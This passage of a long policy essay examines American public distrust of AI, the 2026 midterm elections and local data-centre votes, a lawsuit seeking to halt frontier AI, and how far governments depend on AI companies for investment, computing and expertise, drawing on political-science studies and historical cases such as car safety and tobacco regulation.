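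Most Americans do not defer to the people who build AI. Only 27% told Gallup they trust businesses to use it responsibly. In *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, an opinion article for Time, Johnson (2026) writes that most voters do not trust AI company leaders to make decisions in society's interest. If a knowledge monopoly exists, it influences politicians more than it influences the public.

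Widespread use of AI doesn't show that people accept it, though a defender of Postman could argue that what more than a billion users do matters more than what people tell pollsters. Ipsos found that a strong majority of people use AI tools they don't always trust, and suggests that they fear missing out or becoming irrelevant. An office worker whose colleagues finish their reports in half the time with AI may feel pressure to use it too, even if she would vote for strict rules.

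Wealthy countries with many daily users of AI tend to worry more about it, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

People seem to lack confidence that refusing would work. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, expects self-driving lorries to take his job. He can imagine a different outcome, but he told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

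### How much do voters care?

AI was a middling issue in the 2026 elections. When AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults in October which issues were among the most important to their vote, 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. Respondents could name as many issues as they liked, so the 35% includes many people who would never change their vote over AI. In a Gallup poll that month, half of registered voters called the economy extremely important, half said the same of health care, and 30% said it of data centre construction (Khatib, 2026, *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices*).

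AI looked even less important in Blue Rose Research's ranking of issues. It looked much more important in the exit polls, probably because the polls also covered data centres. Many people are angry about their electricity bills even though they are relaxed about chatbots.

Politicians respond to the opinions they think voters have. Only 6% of senior congressional staff surveyed expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (May 2026). Aides who did not expect this would have had little reason to tell a senator to spend a month on an AI bill.

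Voters who do care about AI also have trouble choosing a party. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. This may be changing, since 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans now call AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). A clear difference between the parties would give voters a choice, but it would also make it harder to find the Republican votes that a strong bill needs in the Senate.

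### Does policy follow opinion?

In the best-known study of this question, published in 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in national policy. They checked whether the government made each change within four years. For each question, they also estimated support among middle-income Americans and among the affluent, defined as those richer than 90% of the population, and recorded which powerful interest groups were for or against the change.

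Gilens and Page found that middle-income support predicted policy fairly well on its own, but hardly at all once they accounted for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups. A policy change had about an 18% chance of adoption when one in five affluent people supported it, and a 45% chance when four in five did. Newspapers reported the study as showing that America was an oligarchy.

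Critics replied that the two income groups usually want the same thing. In 2017 Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%, a gap too small to suggest oligarchy. Gilens and Page answer that people who get what they want only because richer people also want it have no influence of their own. That is true, but when the two groups agree on nine questions in ten, it is hard to tell from the data which of them the government listens to.

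The study also can't measure the influence of billionaires, because a person at the 90th percentile is more likely to be a well-paid engineer than a technology investor.

The affluent may disagree with everyone else about AI, and if they do, both sides' conclusions matter for AI. Ipsos found that people with higher incomes are the least nervous and most positive about AI, but it did not ask whether they want less regulation.

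Gilens and Page also found that even when 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. This finding is less disputed and probably more important here. At that rate, independent safety standards for AI, which 86% of people supported in the Quinnipiac poll, would have less than an even chance of becoming federal law within four years. Baumgartner and colleagues found the same advantage for existing policy when they followed lobbyists.

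### Quiet politics

Averages over hundreds of issues hide large differences between them. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that business influence depends on salience, or how much the public notices and cares about an issue. He studied rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and used newspaper coverage to measure salience. Takeover rules are important, but most voters never think about them. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in power, because politicians left the details to experts and the experts mostly worked for business. Managers had much more trouble getting their way on executive pay, which angered voters.

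If the public isn't following an issue, a politician gains nothing by opposing an industry on it and loses the industry's help. Once the issue is prominent in the news, opposing the industry can win votes, and the industry's expertise counts for less.

AI policy fits this argument quite well. The Senate voted almost unanimously to delete the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws after it became a public controversy. The EU banned nudification systems after the outrage over Grok, but delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems, which few Europeans could describe. New York's governor cut the RAISE Act's fines in private negotiations.

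One weakness of this argument is that journalists write more about an industry that is already in trouble, so some of the defeats may have caused the coverage, or a scandal may have caused both. Public attention also seldom extends to the details of policy. Millions of people may want independent audits of AI companies without having a view on whether auditors need a federal licence, so a company could lose the public argument about audits and still get the licensing rule it wants.

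### Users as allies

People like technology companies' products, which gives the companies an advantage that takeover lawyers lack. Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argued in 2020 that consumers' attachment protects large platforms such as Amazon, Google and Uber. A politician who threatens a platform also threatens something voters use every day.

In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed to limit the number of cars driving for Uber. Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed riders how long they would wait under the limit, and the city soon dropped the plan. But in 2018, after several drivers in the city killed themselves, the council passed a limit. Culpepper and Thelen think the protection a company gets from its customers weakens when people start to think like citizens instead of customers.

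AI companies could draw on similar loyalty from their users. When OpenAI withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Americans are also less likely to expect AI to harm them personally (31%) than to harm society (40%) over the next 20 years, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

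Safety plans, audits and incident reports don't threaten anyone's access to a chatbot, however, so users have had little reason to help the companies oppose them. But if California used the emergency power that its officials proposed in November to shut down a model that millions of people rely on for work, many of them would complain to the governor within hours, even if the company did no lobbying.

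### The data-centre votes

On November 3, 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that they sided against the industry in nearly every one. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

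The measures would restrict construction in various ways. American towns and counties control land use, so they can, for example, refuse to rezone a farm for industry, stop issuing permits for a year, or limit a building's size, noise and water use.

Opponents complained mainly about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city, and if the power company builds new plants and lines to supply it, other customers may have to share the cost. Many centres evaporate water to cool their computers. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, and so do the gas turbines that some companies install because the grid can't provide power quickly enough. Americans have grown more worried about AI's environmental effects over the past year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

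The industry replies that data centres pay a lot of local tax and need few public services. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else, gets a large share of its budget from taxing them. Voters in the 40 other places either didn't believe the promise of tax revenue or didn't think it was worth the trouble.

The record of 40 wins out of 41 overstates opposition in a typical town, since people organise ballot measures where opposition is already strong. But opposition is also strong nationally. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community and 21% supported one. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac, said that AI faces a test of public acceptance when it is tied to a physical place.

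The success of data centre opponents may not carry over to rules for AI models, partly because those rules aren't tied to a particular place. A resident who expects higher bills and noise from a data centre across the road has a lot to lose, knows whom to blame and can easily meet other opponents nearby. Olson would expect such people to organise, but few people would do so over a deadline for incident reports.

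A town also gives up little by refusing a data centre, because its residents can keep using ChatGPT, which runs just as well from one in the next county. They would have to give something up under a law that limited the models themselves. People have fought wind farms and blocks of flats without objecting to electricity or housing, and many of these voters may likewise have objected to having the building nearby rather than to the technology.

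Voters can also pass laws themselves, but only about half the states let citizens put a proposed law on the ballot, and there is no national referendum. In those states, companies may spend far more on a statewide campaign than they would in a small town, as Uber and its allies did on California's Proposition 22. Most rules for AI models have to get past committees, governors and lobbyists.

Local refusals to host data centers could still slow AI down if there were enough of them, because companies need somewhere to put the computers that train their largest models. For now, a company turned down by one town can try another.

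### A lawsuit to stop frontier AI

Some opponents have gone to court rather than through legislatures. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

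Using those warnings in court is clever because an executive who has told the Senate that AI might kill everyone can't easily call the idea ridiculous there. It may also lead executives to say less about the risks in public.

The plaintiffs face several obstacles before a judge considers whether frontier AI is too dangerous to build:

- **The right to sue.** Since 2004, when voters approved a ballot measure backed by business groups, a private plaintiff under the unfair-competition law must have lost money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023 by accepting that a medical association had suffered such a loss when it spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. Attorney General Bonta, who sued OpenAI under the same law four days after the nonprofits, does not have to show any loss.
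- **What legislators have already allowed.** California courts will not use this law to forbid something that another law clearly permits. The companies can argue that SB 53 lets them build frontier models if they publish safety plans and follow them. The nonprofits can answer that regulating an activity is not the same as approving it.
- **The role of judges.** The same courts have sometimes refused to settle complicated questions of economic policy under this law, on the ground that they belong to legislators. Whether to halt the most advanced work in AI is about as large a question of that kind as anyone could bring.
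- **Harm that has not happened.** A warning that AI might destroy humanity is weaker evidence than an injury, and a judge would have to weigh it against the benefits people already get from AI.

An order against five American companies would also leave their foreign competitors free to continue, and a judge would probably hear this objection early in the case.

A complete halt is therefore very unlikely. But if the case survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, the nonprofits could demand internal documents and question executives under oath about the risks.

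## Can governments oversee companies they depend on?

Voters who distrust AI give politicians a reason to regulate it. But governments need investment, computing and technical knowledge, and AI companies supply much of all three, which gives the companies structural power.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account of the problem in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private companies decide whether to build factories and hire people. If they hold back, people lose their jobs and blame the government. Officials cannot order companies to invest, so they have to encourage investment with low taxes, subsidies or light regulation. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business. He later compared the market to a prison for policymakers, because it punishes reform automatically. Investors who expect a new law to cut profits build less or build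 elsewhere, even if they don't intend to influence anyone.

Social Science Works, a German research group, cites Tesla's car factory in the state of Brandenburg as an example. The state let Tesla start building before it had full environmental permission. In 2024, about 65% of voters in the local town opposed an expansion of the site in a non-binding ballot. The council then approved a smaller expansion.

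Better evidence comes from American banking. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many of the same banks on a fixed schedule. In 2014 the economist Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and the researchers found no sign that they were seeking jobs at the banks. California has passed a law on frontier AI models and Congress has not, although by this logic California should be the more lenient regulator because it is home to most of the leading AI companies.

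Dependence also changes over time. The political scientist David Vogel pointed out in 1989 that American business repeatedly lost fights in Congress over pollution, product safety and other issues between about 1965 and 1975. He thought companies have most influence when people worry about the economy, because people who feel rich think their country can afford regulation.

### Growth and share prices

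Investors demonstrated Lindblom's argument two days after the November 2026 elections. The Nasdaq, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on fears that Democrats would scrutinise AI and slow data centre construction. According to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), the index's 100 biggest companies lost $2.5 trillion in value. Investors reacted before anyone had passed a law, and the new Congress would not meet until January.

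A fall like this affects the many voters who own technology shares through their pensions. AI has also become a big driver of the American economy, which grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter, according to NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026). Donald Trump told Americans that their retirement savings had fallen because "the Dumocrats had a big Tuesday", as Mollman (2026) reports in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*.

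The election was only one cause of the drop. The Nasdaq had already fallen about 7% from its early October record as investors worried about interest rates and whether spending on AI would pay off. The drop was also brief. By November 11 the S&P 500, a broader index, had recovered nearly all of the loss, according to Choe (2026) in *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%*.

The fall did not frighten politicians much either. In the following weeks, California published plans for an emergency shutdown power, and Lori Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. A year-long slump would test their resolve much more.

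### Computers, soldiers and experts

European governments run many of their services on computers they rent from American companies. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of Europe's cloud computing market in 2025, and that European providers had about 15%. Moving a ministry's records and software to another provider can take years.

Europe's dependence on American technology companies also makes it dependent on Washington. In 2025, after the US government imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, he lost access to his Microsoft email account, though Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. The EU can still act against the companies. That September, it fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, despite the risk of American retaliation.

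The US military also depends on these companies. In 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. But Trump gave the department six months to find replacements, which suggests it could not do without Claude immediately.

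Many people will be glad that Anthropic refused, but it is strange for a company and a president to fight over how armies may use AI in a contract dispute when Congress could settle such questions by law. Lindblom also argued that the large corporation fits "oddly" with democratic theory, and *The Political Economy of Charles E. Lindblom* suggests that this point may be more important than his one about investment. Anthropic's refusal is a good example, since nobody elected its executives to make these decisions.

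Finally, governments depend on the companies for knowledge. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models from 2022 that Stanford University tracked. Universities once did much of this work with public money. Officials now have fewer people to consult who have built such systems but do not work for the firms selling them.

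### The cryptography pause

The US government's need for this knowledge became urgent in late 2026. Encryption protects payments, messages and passwords with mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, which three days earlier had urged everyone to move to newer methods without them.

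The New York Times had reported on December 3 that both companies had paused their cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government. In their joint statement, the companies did not mention a pause. They said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who thinks slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

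This probably wasn't a polite refusal. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused research at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Google's research had stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, was less sure that every company had complied.

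If the Reuters sources are right, three fierce competitors gave up weeks of work because an agency asked them to. That would be hard to reconcile with the idea that the government is too dependent on them to restrain them. Sam Altman said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking. But the request was partly coercive, because the government had already shown it could take a company's models offline when the Commerce Department did so to Anthropic in June.

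The government also relied on the companies to disclose the weaknesses. The NSA may already have known about them, but no law required the companies to look for or report them. If the companies had kept quiet, officials might have found out only when somebody used the weaknesses in an attack.

Even if the pause was wise, the case is a poor example of democratic oversight, because Congress did not vote on the pause and no court reviewed it. The NSA is now considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and a right to see important findings first, but Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. VandeHei reports that the agency also examines unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and approves of it.

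One reason to be warier is that the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so learning of a new weakness first could let it read other people's messages before anyone fixes the problem. Voters cannot judge how well the agency chooses between using a weakness and getting it fixed if they do not know it is making that choice.

The power may not last either. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math", because foreign companies will do the research that Americans cannot. In the 1990s the US government tried and failed to control the use and export of advanced encryption programs.

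### Who can test the models?

Civilian testers have much less power than the NSA. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of $15 million, roughly a sixth as much. VandeHei thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the top models for dangerous weaknesses. If so, Congress could change that with a sum that is tiny by industry standards.

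The British institute's record suggests that the money would be well spent. By the end of 2025, its staff had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had tested. With that result, a minister does not have to rely on a company's assurance that its model refuses dangerous requests.

But neither body has the legal power to demand an unreleased model, and both test such models under agreements that a company can leave. In April 2024, five months after the leading developers promised at Britain's AI summit to cooperate with testing, Politico reported that most of them had still not given the institute access to their models before release. Access then improved, and later that year British and American officials jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

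A tester who needs a company's consent has to accept its terms on time and access, and has some reason to be tactful about bad results. In September 2025 the American centre published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It needed no permission because anyone can download the models. American officials can therefore examine some Chinese models more freely than unreleased models from companies in California.

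The EU's AI Office can fine a developer that refuses to give it information or access to a model. In the US, the FRONTIER Act would similarly replace some voluntary testing with legal duties.

### Is the size of the companies the problem?

The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the industry, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the discussion should start with whether OpenAI's unaccountable power, linked to Microsoft's, is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful. By early 2025 Microsoft was backing OpenAI, and Amazon and Google were backing Anthropic, though two years earlier a group of new companies had seemed about to challenge the established ones.

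The largest firms sell cloud computing to their rivals and build AI into software that people already use. According to AI Now, these firms gain from the boom in data centres even if AI itself disappoints. Governments help finance the boom through subsidies and contracts, until the industry looks too big to fail. If this is right, testing models one by one will not help much, because each approved model adds to the same companies' power. AI Now concludes that nobody can fight "tech oligarchy" without rejecting the industry's current pursuit of ever larger systems.

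The paper's claim that AI systems often fail at even basic tasks has aged badly, since they now prove famous conjectures. But its argument about power does not depend on AI performing badly. A government will find it harder to give up a product that does a civil servant's work well than one that keeps making mistakes.

Governments still control much of what technology companies need. They grant building permits, regulate electricity, restrict chip sales, award public contracts and run the courts. After the elections, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data centre capacity they expected companies to add in America in 2028. In Texas, which by one estimate has 27% of planned capacity, governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised to halt new approvals until the state has protections for its water and electricity.

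President Trump has already changed his approach in response to the threat of localities refusing data centres. In August 2026 he warned that places that rejected them could end up "backwards and poor". By October he was suggesting that companies pay residents a "dividend".

But these powers are blunt, and they belong to different governments. A governor can block the construction of a data centre but cannot find out what the models inside it can do. The federal government can restrict chips, but this administration wants more data centres. Europe can impose large fines, but it designs few of the chips and trains few of the leading models.

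Lindblom suggested that a government could limit companies' freedom in exchange for assured profits, and public contracts offer a way to do this. An agency could buy only from developers that had passed an independent audit. But a government can also use a contract to weaken a company's safeguards, as the Defense Department tried to do with Anthropic.

### Cars and cigarettes

In the mid-1960s three companies made nearly all American cars, and one of them, General Motors, was the largest company in the country. Car accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year. In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of neglecting safety. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate his personal life, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee. By September Congress had unanimously created federal safety standards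 for cars.

Congress regulated cigarettes far more slowly. The Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. A year later Congress required a mild warning on packets but barred the states from requiring a stronger one. It did not give the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco until 2009.

Cars mattered far more to the American economy than cigarettes did, and a handful of companies dominated each industry, so neither economic dependence nor concentration explains why the two were regulated differently. It seems to have mattered more that a car crash is sudden and visible, while lung cancer appears decades after the first cigarette. Carmakers could also add seat belts and go on selling cars, whereas tobacco companies have no safe version of their product. Tobacco companies also funded research that kept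 the public in doubt.

Members of Congress had been holding hearings on car safety for ten years before the car law passed, and the scandal helped them enact an idea they already had. The industry continued to resist afterward. In 1969, regulators first proposed a rule that would lead to airbags, but airbags became compulsory in all new cars only in the late 1990s.

Two cases cannot prove much, but they suggest that lawmakers will act fastest on AI harms that are sudden, like crashes. The attack on Hugging Face was sudden, and California's officials recommended a shutdown power four months later. When children grow attached to chatbots or workers lose their skills, the harm builds slowly, as it does with smoking. By the time researchers can measure the damage, millions may depend on the product and object to losing it.

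### What could reduce the dependence?

Much of what the public knows about the tobacco companies comes from their own files. In 1994 Merrell Williams, a former paralegal, leaked thousands of pages from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, and lawsuits later forced the industry to release millions more. Whistleblowers could be just as useful in AI, where hardly anyone outside a company can see its unreleased models.

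Protecting employees from dismissal may not be enough to get them to report wrongdoing. In 2010 Alexander Dyck and colleagues studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where federal law often lets an informant keep part of the money the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. California's SB 53 protects employees who report serious risks but does not pay them. Even a share of its maximum fine of $1 million would hardly tempt an engineer to risk a career at a frontier developer.

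Disclosure can change behaviour even if it reveals nothing new. Since 2010 American mining companies have had to include in their financial reports their safety records, which a government website already published. Hans Christensen and colleagues found that injuries and safety violations then fell by roughly a tenth compared with mines whose owners did not have to do this, probably because investors started to notice. But an inspector had checked those records, whereas an AI developer that writes its own risk report can leave out embarrassing information.

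Legislators also need experts of their own. Congress had some until 1995, when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment to save about $20 million a year. The office explained technologies to members of both parties but had no power over companies. Members now get more of their explanations from lobbyists.

Public computing would help researchers more than regulators. Britain spent about £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025. Meta expects to spend about that much on construction every day, so no university will train a frontier model on Isambard. Academics can still use it to study smaller models without asking a company for free computing time. But they still depend on companies, because the machine runs on more than 5,000 Nvidia chips and they need permission to examine the inside of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models.

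The evidence on conflicts of interest is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners grant more patents to firms that later hire them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that government lawyers who later defended companies had generally been tougher on financial fraud in office, perhaps because they wanted to show their skill. A long ban on officials leaving to work for industry could therefore keep good people out of government without making the rest much stricter. Requiring officials to sell their shares in companies they regulate is easier to defend, because an adviser such as David Sacks would know just as much about AI without the investments.

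Governments can use antitrust law against the concentration that worries AI Now. The US Justice Department proved that Google had illegal monopolies in search and in advertising technology, so *Silicon Sovereigns* is too gloomy when it describes government lawyers as "hopelessly outgunned" by the companies' lawyers. But the department filed the search case in 2020 and did not win until 2024. In 2025 the judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI had brought new competition. AI Now had also counted the government's case against Meta among the "major legal wins", but Meta won that case in November 2025.

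Breaking up the AI companies might not make them safer. Regulators would have more laboratories to inspect, and competition might push developers to move faster. But a government can punish a supplier much more easily when it has several to choose from, so rules that make switching easier may help more than a break-up. The EU, for example, is due to ban cloud companies from charging customers for moving to a competitor from January 2027.
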